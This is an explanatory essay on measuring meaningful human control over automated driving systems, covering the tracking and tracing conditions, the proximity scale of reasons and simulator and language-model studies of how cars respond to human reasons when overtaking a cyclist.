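# Measuring Degrees of Tracking and Tracing in Deployed Human-Machine Systems

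## What do tracking and tracing require, and why would anyone measure them by degree?

Meaningful human control is the idea that people should stay in control of what automated systems do, and answerable for it, even when nobody is steering the system directly. The phrase comes from the international debate on autonomous weapons, where the campaign group Article 36 and others insisted that humans keep control of, and moral responsibility for, decisions about lethal force. Researchers have since applied the idea to cars, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and content moderation. Its most influential philosophical version sets two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and recognise their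 own moral responsibility for its behaviour. Engineers, psychologists and philosophers, many of them at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, have tried to assess how far particular systems meet these conditions. Most of their work concerns partly self-driving cars.

### Responsibility gaps

The standards body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2 the human is the driver. A Level 2 system steers and controls the speed, but the person at the wheel must watch the road throughout and step in when something goes wrong, with or without a warning. At Level 3 the car drives and the person must take over on request. At Level 4 nobody in the car has to be ready to drive as long as the car stays within set conditions, and Level 5 has no such conditions. George, Suryana and colleagues note in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful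 Human Control* (2026) that most systems on the market are at Level 2.

The maker of a Level 2 car may know where the system fails and how poorly people monitor a machine that rarely goes wrong, yet its terms and conditions put all responsibility for accidents on the driver. A driver may accept the terms and take the duty seriously, but overestimate what the car can handle or how quickly she could take the wheel. If she then fails to take over in time and someone is hurt, she is responsible under the terms, although the maker had the knowledge she lacked. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) describes this split between knowledge and responsibility and argues that it makes such cars far more prone to accidents.

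Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a case in which harm occurs and it is unclear who should have prevented it or who is answerable for it. Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), writing about learning machines. He thought society must either give them up, which he considered unrealistic, or live with a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. The example of the Level 2 car doesn't depend on machine learning, though, and *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) points out that a large bureaucracy can produce gaps with very little technology. The paper distinguishes four kinds of gap. There may be nobody whom others can fairly blame. People may be unable to explain to one another why they acted as they did. Public officials may be unable to explain their decisions to citizens. Finally,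 the people who design or use a system may lack the awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm, which the paper calls a gap in active responsibility. This last gap exists before any crash, and even if none ever happens, so an investigator can hope to find it in advance.

Some philosophers deny that such gaps are real, or that they are new. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, notes that the framework is neutral in that dispute. It is meant to produce systems with clear lines of responsibility that people can act on, and such systems are worth having whoever is right.

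### The root in the theory of free will

Policymakers had agreed on the phrase "meaningful human control" well before anyone had worked out what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) bases its definition on guidance control, a theory of moral responsibility that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. The theory is compatibilist, meaning that it holds people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes. Compatibilists therefore don't think responsibility requires a special, uncaused power that only humans have. If it did, handing any decision to a machine might be enough to destroy responsibility.

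Fischer and Ravizza hold that a person has guidance control over an action when the mechanism that led to it is moderately responsive to reasons and is the person's own. A responsive mechanism allows the person to recognise reasons and to act on them. An agoraphobic who fully recognises the reason to rescue someone across the street, but is unable to go out, therefore lacks guidance control. Ownership fails in cases such as brainwashing, where the mechanism may respond to many reasons, but those reasons are someone else's. To own a mechanism, people must see that their decisions affect the world and that others may fairly react to them for those effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has taken responsibility for relying on chance, and so cannot blame the coin for the result.

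Responsiveness in this sense is a disposition. It concerns what the person would have done had the reasons been different, which nobody can determine from a single action. The word "moderately" also allows for degrees, since Fischer and Ravizza require responsiveness across a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, but not perfect responsiveness. Anyone who tries to measure control has to deal with both features.

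Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then extend the theory from one person to a person plus a machine. They reason that if an automated system is part of the mechanism through which people act, the two requirements should apply to the whole arrangement of people, devices and rules. In their version, the responsiveness requirement becomes tracking and the ownership requirement becomes tracing.

### Tracking

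In the 2018 definition, a system under meaningful human control must "demonstrably and verifiably" respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, no matter how many layers of software and hardware lie between a person and the final effect. This condition is called "tracking", a word taken from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if their belief would have been different had the facts been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure of tracking with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. Its correct results on new pictures hid the fact that it relied on snow, which happened to be in the background of most wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

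A system has to do what *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) calls world-tracking and reason-tracking. World-tracking means representing the relevant facts accurately enough for the task, and reason-tracking means responding to the values, purposes and changing instructions of the responsible people. A car that fails to detect a motorcyclist fails at world-tracking, and its designers' concern for motorcyclists cannot make up for that.

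The definition of tracking requires that the reasons a system follows be human, but it does not specify whose. A car can therefore go against its driver's wishes and still meet the condition if it follows the reasons of the people who made the traffic rules. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would have the car obey all the rules of the road and some unwritten conventions, but possibly not one driver's private interpretation of them. They also accept that if a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war to carry out an unlawful attack, the weapon tracks the commander's reasons. A system can be under meaningful human control and still do wrong, so a high score does not show that it behaves well.

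Traffic psychology has traditionally focused more on the driver. In 1985 John Michon divided the driving task into strategic planning (where to go and by which route), tactical manoeuvring (overtaking, merging) and operational control (steering, braking, accelerating). Level 2 automation takes over much of the operational work and leaves the rest to the human. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio find this scheme good for describing who does what but too weak as a definition of control, because someone who only typed in a destination could count as being in control, and so could the car's own software. They also include designers, policymakers and society at large, and place all these agents and their reasons on a proximity scale according to how closely they bear on a given behaviour of the system.

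Accounts of tracking differ on which reasons count. The 2018 definition speaks of moral reasons. Later Delft work uses "reasons" for any intention, goal or plan that may carry moral weight, and Kozlovski describes the word as a placeholder that lets designers adapt the framework to different settings. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* argues that a system must track normative reasons, the considerations that really do count for or against an action, and that a version of the framework that tracks the wrong kind is morally problematic. If a driver in a hurry wants to squeeze past a cyclist, the cyclist's safety counts against doing so whether or not the driver thinks about it. A researcher who compares the car's behaviour with what the driver wanted would record good tracking if the car squeezed past, but on the normative reading the car would have tracked badly.

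Kozlovski adds that reasons, once weighed, do not always favour one action. When two options are equally defensible, an evaluator who accepts only one answer will mark a reasonable choice as a failure, and better measurement would not remove this difficulty. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves expect people who agree on the definition to disagree about whether a given system meets it, because they disagree about the norms the system should follow.

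The remaining question is whether behaviour varies with the reasons. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) compares a tracking system to a thermometer, whose mercury responds to changes in temperature but not to changes in humidity alone. A fair test of a car should therefore check that it slows down when a child appears at the kerb and that it does not slow down because an advertising hoarding has changed colour. The test should also cover the whole system, since Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make clear that the machine need not do all the responding itself and that the humans in the system can do it. A separate lane that keeps pedestrians away from a car that handles them badly may help just as much.

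### Tracing

We hold a drunk driver responsible for a crash even if she was too drunk to control the car, because we trace her responsibility back to when she chose to drink knowing that she would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea of tracing from one person's past to a chain of people. Their definition requires that at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system understands, or is in a position to understand, its capabilities and possible effects. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions to them because of what the system does.

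How much knowledge this takes is unsettled. Kozlovski asks whether it is enough to know how a system typically behaves or whether one needs expert knowledge of its inner logic, and observes that the framework is deliberately vague here so that designers can adapt it. The phrase "in a position to" loosens the requirement further, since a driver who never opened the manual might meet it even though she would fail any test of what she knows.

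The 2018 definition has no separate clause on the ability to use the system, but in their discussion the two philosophers want people who are technically and psychologically capable of doing their part. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) makes this explicit, stating that a person is more meaningfully in control the more theoretical knowledge and practical skill they have. A person can have the knowledge without the skill, as when a driver can recite every situation in which her car fails but is too slow, distracted or out of practice to catch the failure.

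Awareness of one's own responsibility is a separate matter, and a signature does not establish it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that a weapon may be outside meaningful human control if military commanders do not perceive its actions as their own, however strictly the law holds them responsible for it. The same would apply to a driver who clicked "accept" on a touchscreen but did not perceive the car's actions as their own.

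Tracing also requires one person to have both knowledge and moral awareness at the same time. The Level 2 car fails this condition because its maker has the knowledge and its driver has the moral awareness.

### Why degrees

The 2018 conditions are formulated as necessary conditions, which a system either meets or does not, but the surrounding text uses terms of degree. It refers to "sufficient" responsiveness and to a reasonable threshold for how reliably a system responds to the world. The requirement also varies with context, so a care robot should respond more to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. In 2019, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio reinterpreted the conditions as criteria for assessing the extent to which a system is under meaningful human control. By 2022, the Delft group was writing that its exercise "is not binary" and was using an evaluation cascade, a table that rates agents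 on four aspects of tracing and reduces the ratings to one score.

There are good reasons to measure tracking and tracing by degree. Knowledge, skill and responsiveness vary in amount, and a car may respond to cyclists in daylight but miss them at dusk. A strict yes-or-no test would also be of little use to an engineer, since nearly every system would fail it and the result wouldn't distinguish systems that nearly passed from those that fell far short. *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana's (2026) Delft dissertation, includes the proposition that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control".

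Santoni de Sio and colleagues say it is beyond the theory's scope to determine what degree of control makes a person a suitable bearer of responsibility, or how much responsibility that person should bear. They think this depends on further philosophical, cultural and social matters. They also concede that notions such as reason-responsiveness will always keep a qualitative element. A score could therefore show that one car does better than another, or that drivers are the weakest part of a particular system. To show that a responsibility gap had closed, somebody would first have to defend a threshold on moral and legal grounds.

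### From conditions to things one can observe

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to bring the conditions closer to practice. An interdisciplinary group at Delft, they brainstormed their way to four "actionable properties", which later questionnaires take as their starting point:

- The system has an explicit *moral operational design domain*, meaning a stated range of situations in which it is able to operate and also ought to, and it stays inside that range.
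- Humans and machine have compatible representations of the task, of the surroundings and of each other's abilities and limits.
- The relevant people have the ability and the authority to control the system, so that nobody carries more responsibility than their authority covers, or has more authority than they are able to use.
- Explicit links connect what the system does with the decisions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

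The properties do not match the tracking and tracing conditions exactly. The moral domain serves both conditions. The links between actions and decisions must be open to inspection, for instance through logs, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the 2018 account did. A system could therefore meet the tracing condition but lack the corresponding property.

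A concept that can't be measured directly has to be measured through a proxy, something observable that takes its place. George and colleagues, for example, had drivers in a simulator rate seven statements from 1 to 10. They used "I felt that the automated vehicle understood my intentions" as a proxy for compatible representations, and a statement about feeling responsible as a proxy for the links to a responsible human. None of the seven statements is a proxy for the moral domain.

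Such proxies need construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after, and reliability, the degree to which it gives the same result when the rater or the occasion changes. A measure can have one without the other. For example, two people with the same recording will agree to a fraction of a second on when a driver grabbed the wheel, but that time doesn't show whether she knew she would be responsible for a crash. Suryana concludes from simulator work that behavioural data can capture aspects of tracking, but that behaviour alone is not enough to infer tracing. A test may also have good construct validity in the laboratory but not in traffic. Ecological validity is the degree to which results from a test setting hold in real use.

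Validity is the harder standard to meet, partly because authors define the concept differently. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) summarises tracing as the presence of one or more humans who are able to exert control and who carry moral responsibility. This summary omits understanding of the system, which is half of the 2018 definition. A researcher who starts from it will look for someone who could intervene, while one who starts from the 2018 text will look for someone who knows what the machine can do, yet both will report a result for "tracing". George and colleagues also object that earlier studies drew conclusions about meaningful human control from interviews whose questions were not written to measure it. It is therefore worth checking which part of which condition a measure bears on, whatever it is called.

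## What does the proximity scale order, and is it a measurement?

Within the tracking condition, the proximity scale mainly addresses the problem of which reasons a system should respond to, and whose. An engineer building a car that responds to "the relevant reasons of the relevant people" needs a list of candidate reasons and a way to relate them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio feared that without a common framework, designers would pick reasons arbitrarily. Their scale arranges reasons by how closely each one influences what the system does.

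### Proximal and distal reasons

The idea comes from the philosophy of action, which studies how people's reasons explain what they do. Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out in 1957 that intentions can be closer to or further from an action. Someone may open a door intentionally, enter a flat with the intention of stealing, or intend to go to the cinema tonight without having done anything yet. Alfred Mele calls intentions for the present moment proximal and intentions for a later time distal. Michael Bratman argued that distal intentions usually belong to larger plans, which people tend not to reconsider and which limit what else they can consistently intend. Joseph Raz added rules and norms, which organise people's smaller intentions much as plans do.

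Mecacci and Santoni de Sio connect these ideas with Michon's three levels of driving. Operational tasks such as braking correspond to proximal intentions, and strategic planning corresponds to distal ones. They extend the scale beyond Michon's model by adding norms and values. Anscombe and Bratman used a person's reasons to make sense of that person's own action, whereas the scale relates the reasons of many people to the behaviour of a system that includes machines.

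Time and complexity determine where a reason falls on the proximity scale. Distal reasons generally lie further from the behaviour in time, and they contain proximal reasons as components. The plan to drive home includes taking a certain road, which in turn includes braking, turning right at the crossroads and accelerating. The intention to brake usually has no further components. Only the relative position of two reasons matters. When someone on Earth steers a rover on Mars, the rover reacts about 14 minutes later, but the delay does not change the order of the reasons.

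People often have distal reasons without any proximal ones. For example, a train passenger plans to arrive at a certain time but never forms an intention about the train's speed in a particular bend. The scale can therefore include people who never touch the controls. Drivers and other users typically have the most proximal reasons. Governments express more distal reasons through laws that constrain individual plans, and society's values and norms are the most distal. Designers' reasons fall somewhere between those of society and the driver.

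### One overtaking manoeuvre

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, put an ordinary traffic situation to 18 experts on automated vehicles. A car is taking a passenger to an important meeting and comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty at the moment. Suppose that the law also demands a wide gap when passing a cyclist. The reasons would then fall roughly in this order, from nearest to furthest:

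| Reason | Who typically has it |
|---|---|
| Steer left now | The driver, if someone is driving by hand |
| Pass the cyclist | The driver or passenger |
| Reach the meeting on time | The driver or passenger |
| Keep a fixed margin around all cyclists | The car's designers |
| Leave the legal gap and stay behind the line | Legislators and regulators |
| Do not endanger others to save time | Society |

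The usual diagram of the scale has society at one end and drivers and passengers at the other. It has no place for other road users, including the cyclist, who has the most to lose. Their interests enter through laws and norms, unless an evaluator adds them as agents in their own right.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer a simple algorithm to show how a designer could use such an order. The car responds to a proximal reason only if that reason does not conflict with a more distal one, and it responds to the most proximal reason that passes this test. In the example, the car would stay behind the cyclist as long as the double line continued, however late the passenger was.

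The experts consistently put safety first, but they would allow a limited breach of the traffic rules where strict compliance would defeat other important values. Safety and legality both lie towards the distal end of the scale, yet the experts gave them different weight. The researchers recruited these 18 people through their own networks and referrals, so the answers cannot settle what a car ought to do. They do show that these experts do not weigh reasons simply by their distance on the scale.

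### An order without distances

The proximity scale gives an order, which is a measurement only in a weak sense. The table shows that the wish to be on time is more distal than the intention to steer left, but not by how much, because proximity has no unit. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that they do not intend proximity as an absolute value. They regard the scale as continuous and its classes as convenient divisions that others may draw differently for other purposes.

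The table also contains nothing about what the car does, so it would be the same for a car that waits and for one that forces the cyclist off the road. A tracking score has to compare behaviour with reasons, and the scale covers only the reasons. In the thermometer comparison that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues use, the scale can help someone choose what the mercury should follow, but it does not provide a reading.

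Even the order is not always clear. It is fairly clear within one person's plan, because the smaller intentions are parts of the larger one. It is less clear between people, since a law on passing distances does not consist of drivers' intentions. Ordering by time can also conflict with ordering by complexity. For example, a speed limit may be decades old but very simple, while a driver's plan for the evening may be an hour old but elaborate. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give no rule for combining time and complexity.

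Authors have placed similar reasons differently. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat a driver's wish to get home safely as a distal reason, which can override what she wants at the moment. Calvert and Mecacci (2020), in *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, classify the intention to avoid an accident as tactical and the wish for a short journey as strategic, which makes hurry the more distal reason. They do not use the two-rule algorithm, but a car that applied it to their classification would let the driver's hurry override the cyclist's safety.

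Nearness to the behaviour is also different from strength of control. In a fictional example from Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, John passes a crash on his way home and does not want to stop. He grabs the wheel and presses the accelerator, but the car disconnects both, pulls over and tells him to get out and help. The designers have given priority to the legal duty of rescue, which is more distal than John's plan to go home. John's intention to accelerate is the most proximal reason in the example, and it has no effect.

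A system can also be responsive to a driver's proximal reasons but not to more distal ones. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry, killing the Tesla's driver. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that the car would have stopped if he had braked in time, so it was responsive to his proximal reasons. It was not responsive to his intention to arrive safely, since it detected neither the lorry nor his inability to intervene. An evaluator who looked only at proximal reasons would have rated the car highly.

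Distance also does not determine how much a reason should count. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio note that their algorithm favours safety and social rules over individual freedom, and that a designer could write one that gives some proximal reasons priority. The reasons would have the same order on the proximity scale under either algorithm.

### Later versions

Calvert and Mecacci broke tracking and tracing down into parts, which is a step towards scoring them. Their taxonomy of tracking starts with the agents, from the driver to society, and attaches reasons to them along the proximity scale. Their taxonomy of tracing separates knowledge and capacity from moral awareness, with entries such as training, experience and a clear understanding of one's role. A researcher can look for an indicator of driving experience much more easily than for an indicator of tracing as a whole.

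In the same paper, Calvert and Mecacci call meaningful human control a ratio, but hold that nobody can establish a maximum for it, even in theory. They think only comparisons are realistic, for example that one agent is more aware of her role than another, or that an element of control has increased since an earlier time. When they built a mathematical model of a car overtaking a cyclist, they left out norms, values and law as too complex and kept one reason for safety and one for a short journey. This removed the distal end of the scale, the part the philosophers had added to Michon's work, from the calculation.

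Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023) took a different approach in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*. Their Integrated System Proximity framework adds designers and policymakers to the human agents, and adds rows for the vehicle and the infrastructure below the human row. The reasons in these rows are human reasons that people have built into technology. *Automated Vehicles*, their plain-language version of the framework, gives the example of a car whose sensors work badly in low light. The human reason is to avoid hurting anyone. Designers can build it into the vehicle by allowing automated driving only in sufficient daylight, and lawmakers can support it by prohibiting use outside those conditions. Builders of automated metros put the same reason into the infrastructure by separating the tracks from people and other traffic, so the train has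 fewer hazards to recognise.

For each human reason in the rows, an evaluator can check whether the vehicle and the road reflect it, and record a gap if they do not. In principle she could count the gaps, but the framework does not produce a score, and a count would give a missing road marking the same weight as a missing law. The framework also distinguishes two ways of improving control over time. Drivers and software can learn from events on the road (implicit proximal updating), and people further away can change the software, the law or driver training (explicit distal updating). Comparing a system before and after such a change would suit the relative kind of measurement that Calvert and Mecacci thought possible.

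Calvert, Johnsen and George do not treat the scale as a precise instrument. They write that a component's exact position on it is "not critical" and that some of their placements are open to discussion. For example, they place the automated driving software on the distal side of the vehicle row, but their process diagram shows the software and the driver as the two proximal agents.

Calvert's 2025 framework extends the approach to any autonomous system, with three layers around the technology. The innermost layer contains the technology and its user, with a remote supervisor on its edge. The next contains designers, user training and the operating environment, and the outermost contains government, regulators and society. By this stage the scale orders organisations and parts of a system more than it orders reasons. This change matters because one person can have reasons at several distances.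 The passenger in the car is close to the technology, but her plan to reach the meeting is more distal than her wish to pass the cyclist.

Calvert mostly contributes a procedure for scoring, in which an evaluator identifies the subsystems, asks who can influence each one and how, and adapts the questions to a field such as healthcare. He says the proximity scale remains abstract, so he and others developed a quantitative evaluation of tracing instead. He finds tracking harder to capture because someone still has to define and validate the human reasons for each system.

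Suryana's dissertation includes the proposition that a car which responds to human reasons needs a way to identify the relevant people and a way to quantify their reasons. The scale helps with identifying the people. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) quantifies the reasons of a policymaker, a cyclist and a driver by scoring, from 0 to 1, how well the car's behaviour satisfies each of them. The policymaker's score is 1 while the car keeps to its side of the road and falls as it crosses the centre line. The cyclist's score falls if the car comes too close or follows closely for too long, and the driver's falls if the car is stuck behind the cyclist for longer than a set time. The researchers had to choose the thresholds and how fast each score drops, and none of the formulas contains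 a term for proximity.

### When reasons leave the answer open

Even after we choose the people and the formulas, there may be no single right action. Kozlovski builds his objection on Raz, who held that reason usually permits several options without requiring any one of them. A person choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist may find that neither is better, although it would be odd to call them exactly equal. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination.

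Reasons may also have no common unit. People can judge one immigration policy less just than another, but they have no unit of justice for stating the difference. Kozlovski argues that if each reason had a numerical "proximity value", designers would have to invent a unit that may not exist. He imagines software that advises an officer on a mutiny over unpaid wages. A programmer could assign a number to every consideration and calculate the best response, but he finds this absurd because several responses are valid and no calculation can reveal a best one.

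This goes too far as a criticism of the scale itself. Kozlovski infers from words such as "ordered" and "most proximal" that the scale assigns values to reasons, but an order doesn't need a unit, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio disclaim absolute values. He also conflates proximity, weight and importance, and John's story shows why they must be kept distinct. The objection is stronger against the two-rule algorithm, which always prioritizes the more distal reason in a conflict and so gives a definite answer even where the reasons allow several.

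The objection is even stronger against a tracking score. Suppose the car waits behind the cyclist for two minutes. An evaluator who gives some weight to the passenger's punctuality will mark it down, while one who considers only the cyclist and the law will give it full marks. Their scores for the same behaviour differ because they had already made different choices about whose reasons count.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that someone has to make this choice. They hold that an automated vehicle should respond to some distal reasons of its driver and some of other people in society, but they leave open which ones, since reasonable people and policymakers may disagree on this normative question. On this view the choice belongs to society, and the scale only shows the options. Calvert and Mecacci mention that one society might allow more freedom to a driver rushing to the emergency room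 than to one rushing to work, and another might not. Calvert and colleagues want governments to take the lead, together with carmakers and organisations that represent drivers. These groups would list the relevant human reasons, note which ones policy documents already state, and check which ones laws and control systems include.

Counting only objectively good reasons does not let an evaluator avoid the choice if those reasons are the same for everyone. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a system tracking such reasons is not tracking any particular person's reasons, so its responsiveness does not help show who is responsible for what it does.

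The appeal to society is a good reply to disagreement about whose reasons count, but it does not remove underdetermination. Once a society has fixed its list and its priorities, overtaking now and waiting ten seconds may both be acceptable. Kozlovski suggests that a system could detect such cases and refer them to a person, which suits a hospital better than a car two seconds from a cyclist. Designers could also pick one of several legitimate readings of a criterion and apply it throughout. More simply, an evaluator could accept a range of behaviour as good tracking and mark down only what falls outside it. The people who chose the reasons would still have to set the limits of that range.

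## Can the system itself be tested for responsiveness to human reasons?

Suppose an automated car waits behind a cyclist on a road with a solid centre line. It may be waiting because crossing the line is illegal, because an oncoming car leaves too little room, or because its software never overtakes anything. The waiting looks the same in each case, so a single correct action is weak evidence of tracking. An evaluator has to change the conditions, for instance by repeating the run without oncoming traffic, and see whether the car behaves differently.

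### Paired situations

Santoni de Sio and colleagues want a system's behaviour to be "capable to covary" with its controllers' reasons. Showing this requires observing the system in at least two situations, ideally ones that differ in only one reason, so that nothing else can explain a difference in behaviour.

The tester also needs pairs in which only something irrelevant changes, such as a roadside advert that should not slow a car down. One pair of each kind isn't enough, since a car may respond to oncoming lorries but miss oncoming motorcycles.

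She must also decide beforehand which way each reason should change the car's behaviour, because otherwise she could count any change as responsiveness. This is difficult. When Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 experts about overtaking a cyclist, one treated safety as a reason to stay behind and avoid a risky manoeuvre, while another treated it as a reason to overtake, because a slow car disrupts traffic.

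### CARE-Drive

Some researchers now use vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text, to interpret traffic and recommend manoeuvres. These models readily explain their recommendations, but the reasons they give may not be what produced the decision. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the decisions such models make with and without a list of human reasons.

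The scenario comes from a video of a Tesla that stayed behind a cyclist on a road with double solid yellow lines. Each model received a still image from the driving simulator CARLA, text giving speeds and distances, and an instruction to choose between staying behind and overtaking. One version of the instruction told the model only that it was making decisions for an automated vehicle. The other added the 13 kinds of reason the experts had named, including safety, rule compliance, efficiency, comfort and fairness, put avoiding physical harm first, and gave principles for weighing the rest. Some versions also told the model to reason step by step, or to compare the two options as separate branches before deciding.

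The researchers ran each version 30 times on each of three OpenAI models. The opposite lane was empty, and the car had been following the cyclist for 24 seconds. The table shows how many times out of 30 each model chose to overtake.

| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Role and reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Role, reasons, step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
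| Role, reasons, compared branches | 30 | 25 | 11 |

Only the instruction changed, so the added text must have caused the shift. This comparison shows that the models follow guidance about what to value, but not that they respond to changes in the situation, because the road, the cyclist and the traffic were the same in every run. The guidance also presented legality as one consideration to weigh against others, which a model could take as permission to cross the line. The researchers always supplied all 13 reasons together, so the results don't show which of them mattered.

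A second stage came closer to a test of tracking. The researchers kept GPT-4.1, the list of reasons and the compared branches, and put an oncoming car in the image. They then varied the time left before a collision with that car, whether another vehicle was waiting behind, whether the passenger was in a hurry, and how long the car had been following the cyclist. They also varied whether the model could write at any length or only a few sentences. All combinations, at 30 runs each, make 3,600 decisions. A logistic regression, which estimates how each factor shifts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, gave these predictions:

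| Change from the starting case | Predicted probability of overtaking |
|---|---|
| None (1.7 seconds to collision, nobody behind, no hurry, 12 seconds of following, unlimited answer) | 12.4% |
| 8.5 seconds to collision | 74.3% |
| Vehicle behind | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| 24 seconds of following | 11.9% |
| Answer limited to a few sentences | 0.2% |

The response to the oncoming car is the best evidence of tracking in the study, since the model overtook more often when there was more room. How long the car had been following the cyclist had no significant effect, although longer following is supposed to make both the cyclist and the driver more uncomfortable. The passenger's hurry made overtaking less likely. It is hard to see why hurry should count against overtaking, even if a good driver arguably gives it no weight. The model may treat the mention of a hurried passenger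 as a cue for caution.

The length of the answer had a larger coefficient than any of the reasons. Answer length is not a reason for or against overtaking, so the test exposed a dependence that a tracking system should not have. This dependence also creates a practical problem. In the researchers' earlier trials, GPT-4.1 took about 17 to 20 seconds to answer with no length limit and about 4 to 6 seconds to give a short answer. Without the limit, its decisions varied with the traffic but often came after the oncoming car had passed. When restricted to short answers, it almost never overtook if a car was coming, however much room there was.

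In those trials, with unlimited answers and compared branches, GPT-4.1 overtook in 77% of runs on an empty road and in 93% when an oncoming car was 8.5 seconds away. A system that tracked safety would overtake less often with a car approaching. Suryana and colleagues count the 93% as strong agreement with expert judgment, but the experts had judged a scene with an empty opposite lane.

Their standard for a correct answer has other weaknesses. They report that a clear majority of the experts recommended overtaking. In the published interviews, only one expert said outright that the car should stay behind, but only about six argued that it should overtake, and the questions asked what the car would do. The list of reasons and the correct answer both came from these interviews, so some agreement between them is to be expected. The researchers then picked the model and reasoning method that agreed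 best with this answer, and they acknowledge that the responsiveness they found may partly depend on that choice.

The test also had a double yellow line in every scene, so it cannot show whether the law affected the decision. Running the same scenes with a broken line would have shown this. All 360 explanations the researchers checked included the fact that crossing was illegal, but a model's explanation can include a factor that had no influence on its choice, which is the problem that motivated the study.

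In the second stage, the image stayed the same and only the text changed. The researchers described details such as a passenger's impatience or a car's speed in the text, so the model didn't have to detect them. The test therefore examines how the model weighs facts it is given, and it would not reveal a car's failure to see oncoming traffic. The researchers concede that the responses may also depend on the wording. A tester could check this by expressing the same reason in several ways and by adding urgent-sounding phrases that are irrelevant to the trip.

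Suryana and colleagues report a systematic association between reasons and decisions, but make no claim about whether the model uses the reasons internally. They note that they ran few repetitions and studied only one manoeuvre. They left out newer models such as GPT-5.2 because of cost and access, so their figures cover only the three models tested. The method needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so anyone could repeat it on another model.

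### A car that learns to overtake

Instead of inferring from outside what moves a model, designers can write the reasons into the car as formulas. They can then look up what the car would do if a reason changed. Calvert and Mecacci did this in 2020 for a simulated Level 4 car that meets a weaving cyclist 200 times and learns from each encounter. They define the degree of control as follows:

- Control = tracking + tracing
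- Tracking = safety score + duration score
- Tracing = knowledge × capacity

The safety score rises with the car's sideways distance to the cyclist and to the centre line, and falls with speed. The duration score falls as the car takes longer to get past and as its speed moves further from its preferred speed. Knowledge grows with the number of encounters, and capacity shrinks with the share of them that went badly. The car overtakes as soon as twice the product of knowledge, capacity and safety exceeds the duration score. Waiting lowers the duration score, and so lowers the safety score required for overtaking.

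Once the car starts to overtake, the model does not revise that decision. If the cyclist swerves into the car's path, the model records a "bad experience" and makes the car leave slightly more room in future. Over the 200 encounters, bad experiences became rarer, the car passed sooner and the control score went up. The car learned to leave more room but kept its preferred speed of 12 metres per second throughout.

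Calvert and Mecacci formalised distances, speed, passing time and past performance. They assumed that drivers or designers are aware of their moral role, and so dropped moral awareness from the tracing formula. They also assumed that the operational reasons, which concern the handling of the manoeuvre itself, were satisfied. In 2022, Santoni de Sio and colleagues explained that this work needed assumptions because researchers know too little about many of the links. For some links, such as the influence of societal values on acceptable risk, they could not make a reasonable assumption, so these stayed conceptual.

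These choices change what the score means. The tracing condition concerns a person who understands the system, but here "knowledge" is mostly a count of the car's own encounters, which rises whether or not any human learns anything. Part of the increase in the control score is therefore built in. Adding tracking to tracing also lets a high value of one offset a low value of the other, whereas the 2018 definition requires both. Calvert and Mecacci acknowledge that the sum and the equal weights are arbitrary, with no evidence for or against them. They present the case as a demonstration of the mechanism and warn against reading much into the absolute values.

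### Reasons as scores in the planner

In 2025, Suryana and colleagues used their scores for the policymaker, the cyclist and the driver to supervise a simulated car as it drove. The car looks for a new path whenever any score drops below 0.7. Its planner normally treats the wrong side of the road almost like an obstacle, but may relax this restriction during the new search. Without supervision, the car followed the cyclist all the way and reached its goal after 35 seconds. With supervision, the driver's score fell below the threshold at 11.5 seconds, and the car overtook the cyclist and arrived after 18 seconds.

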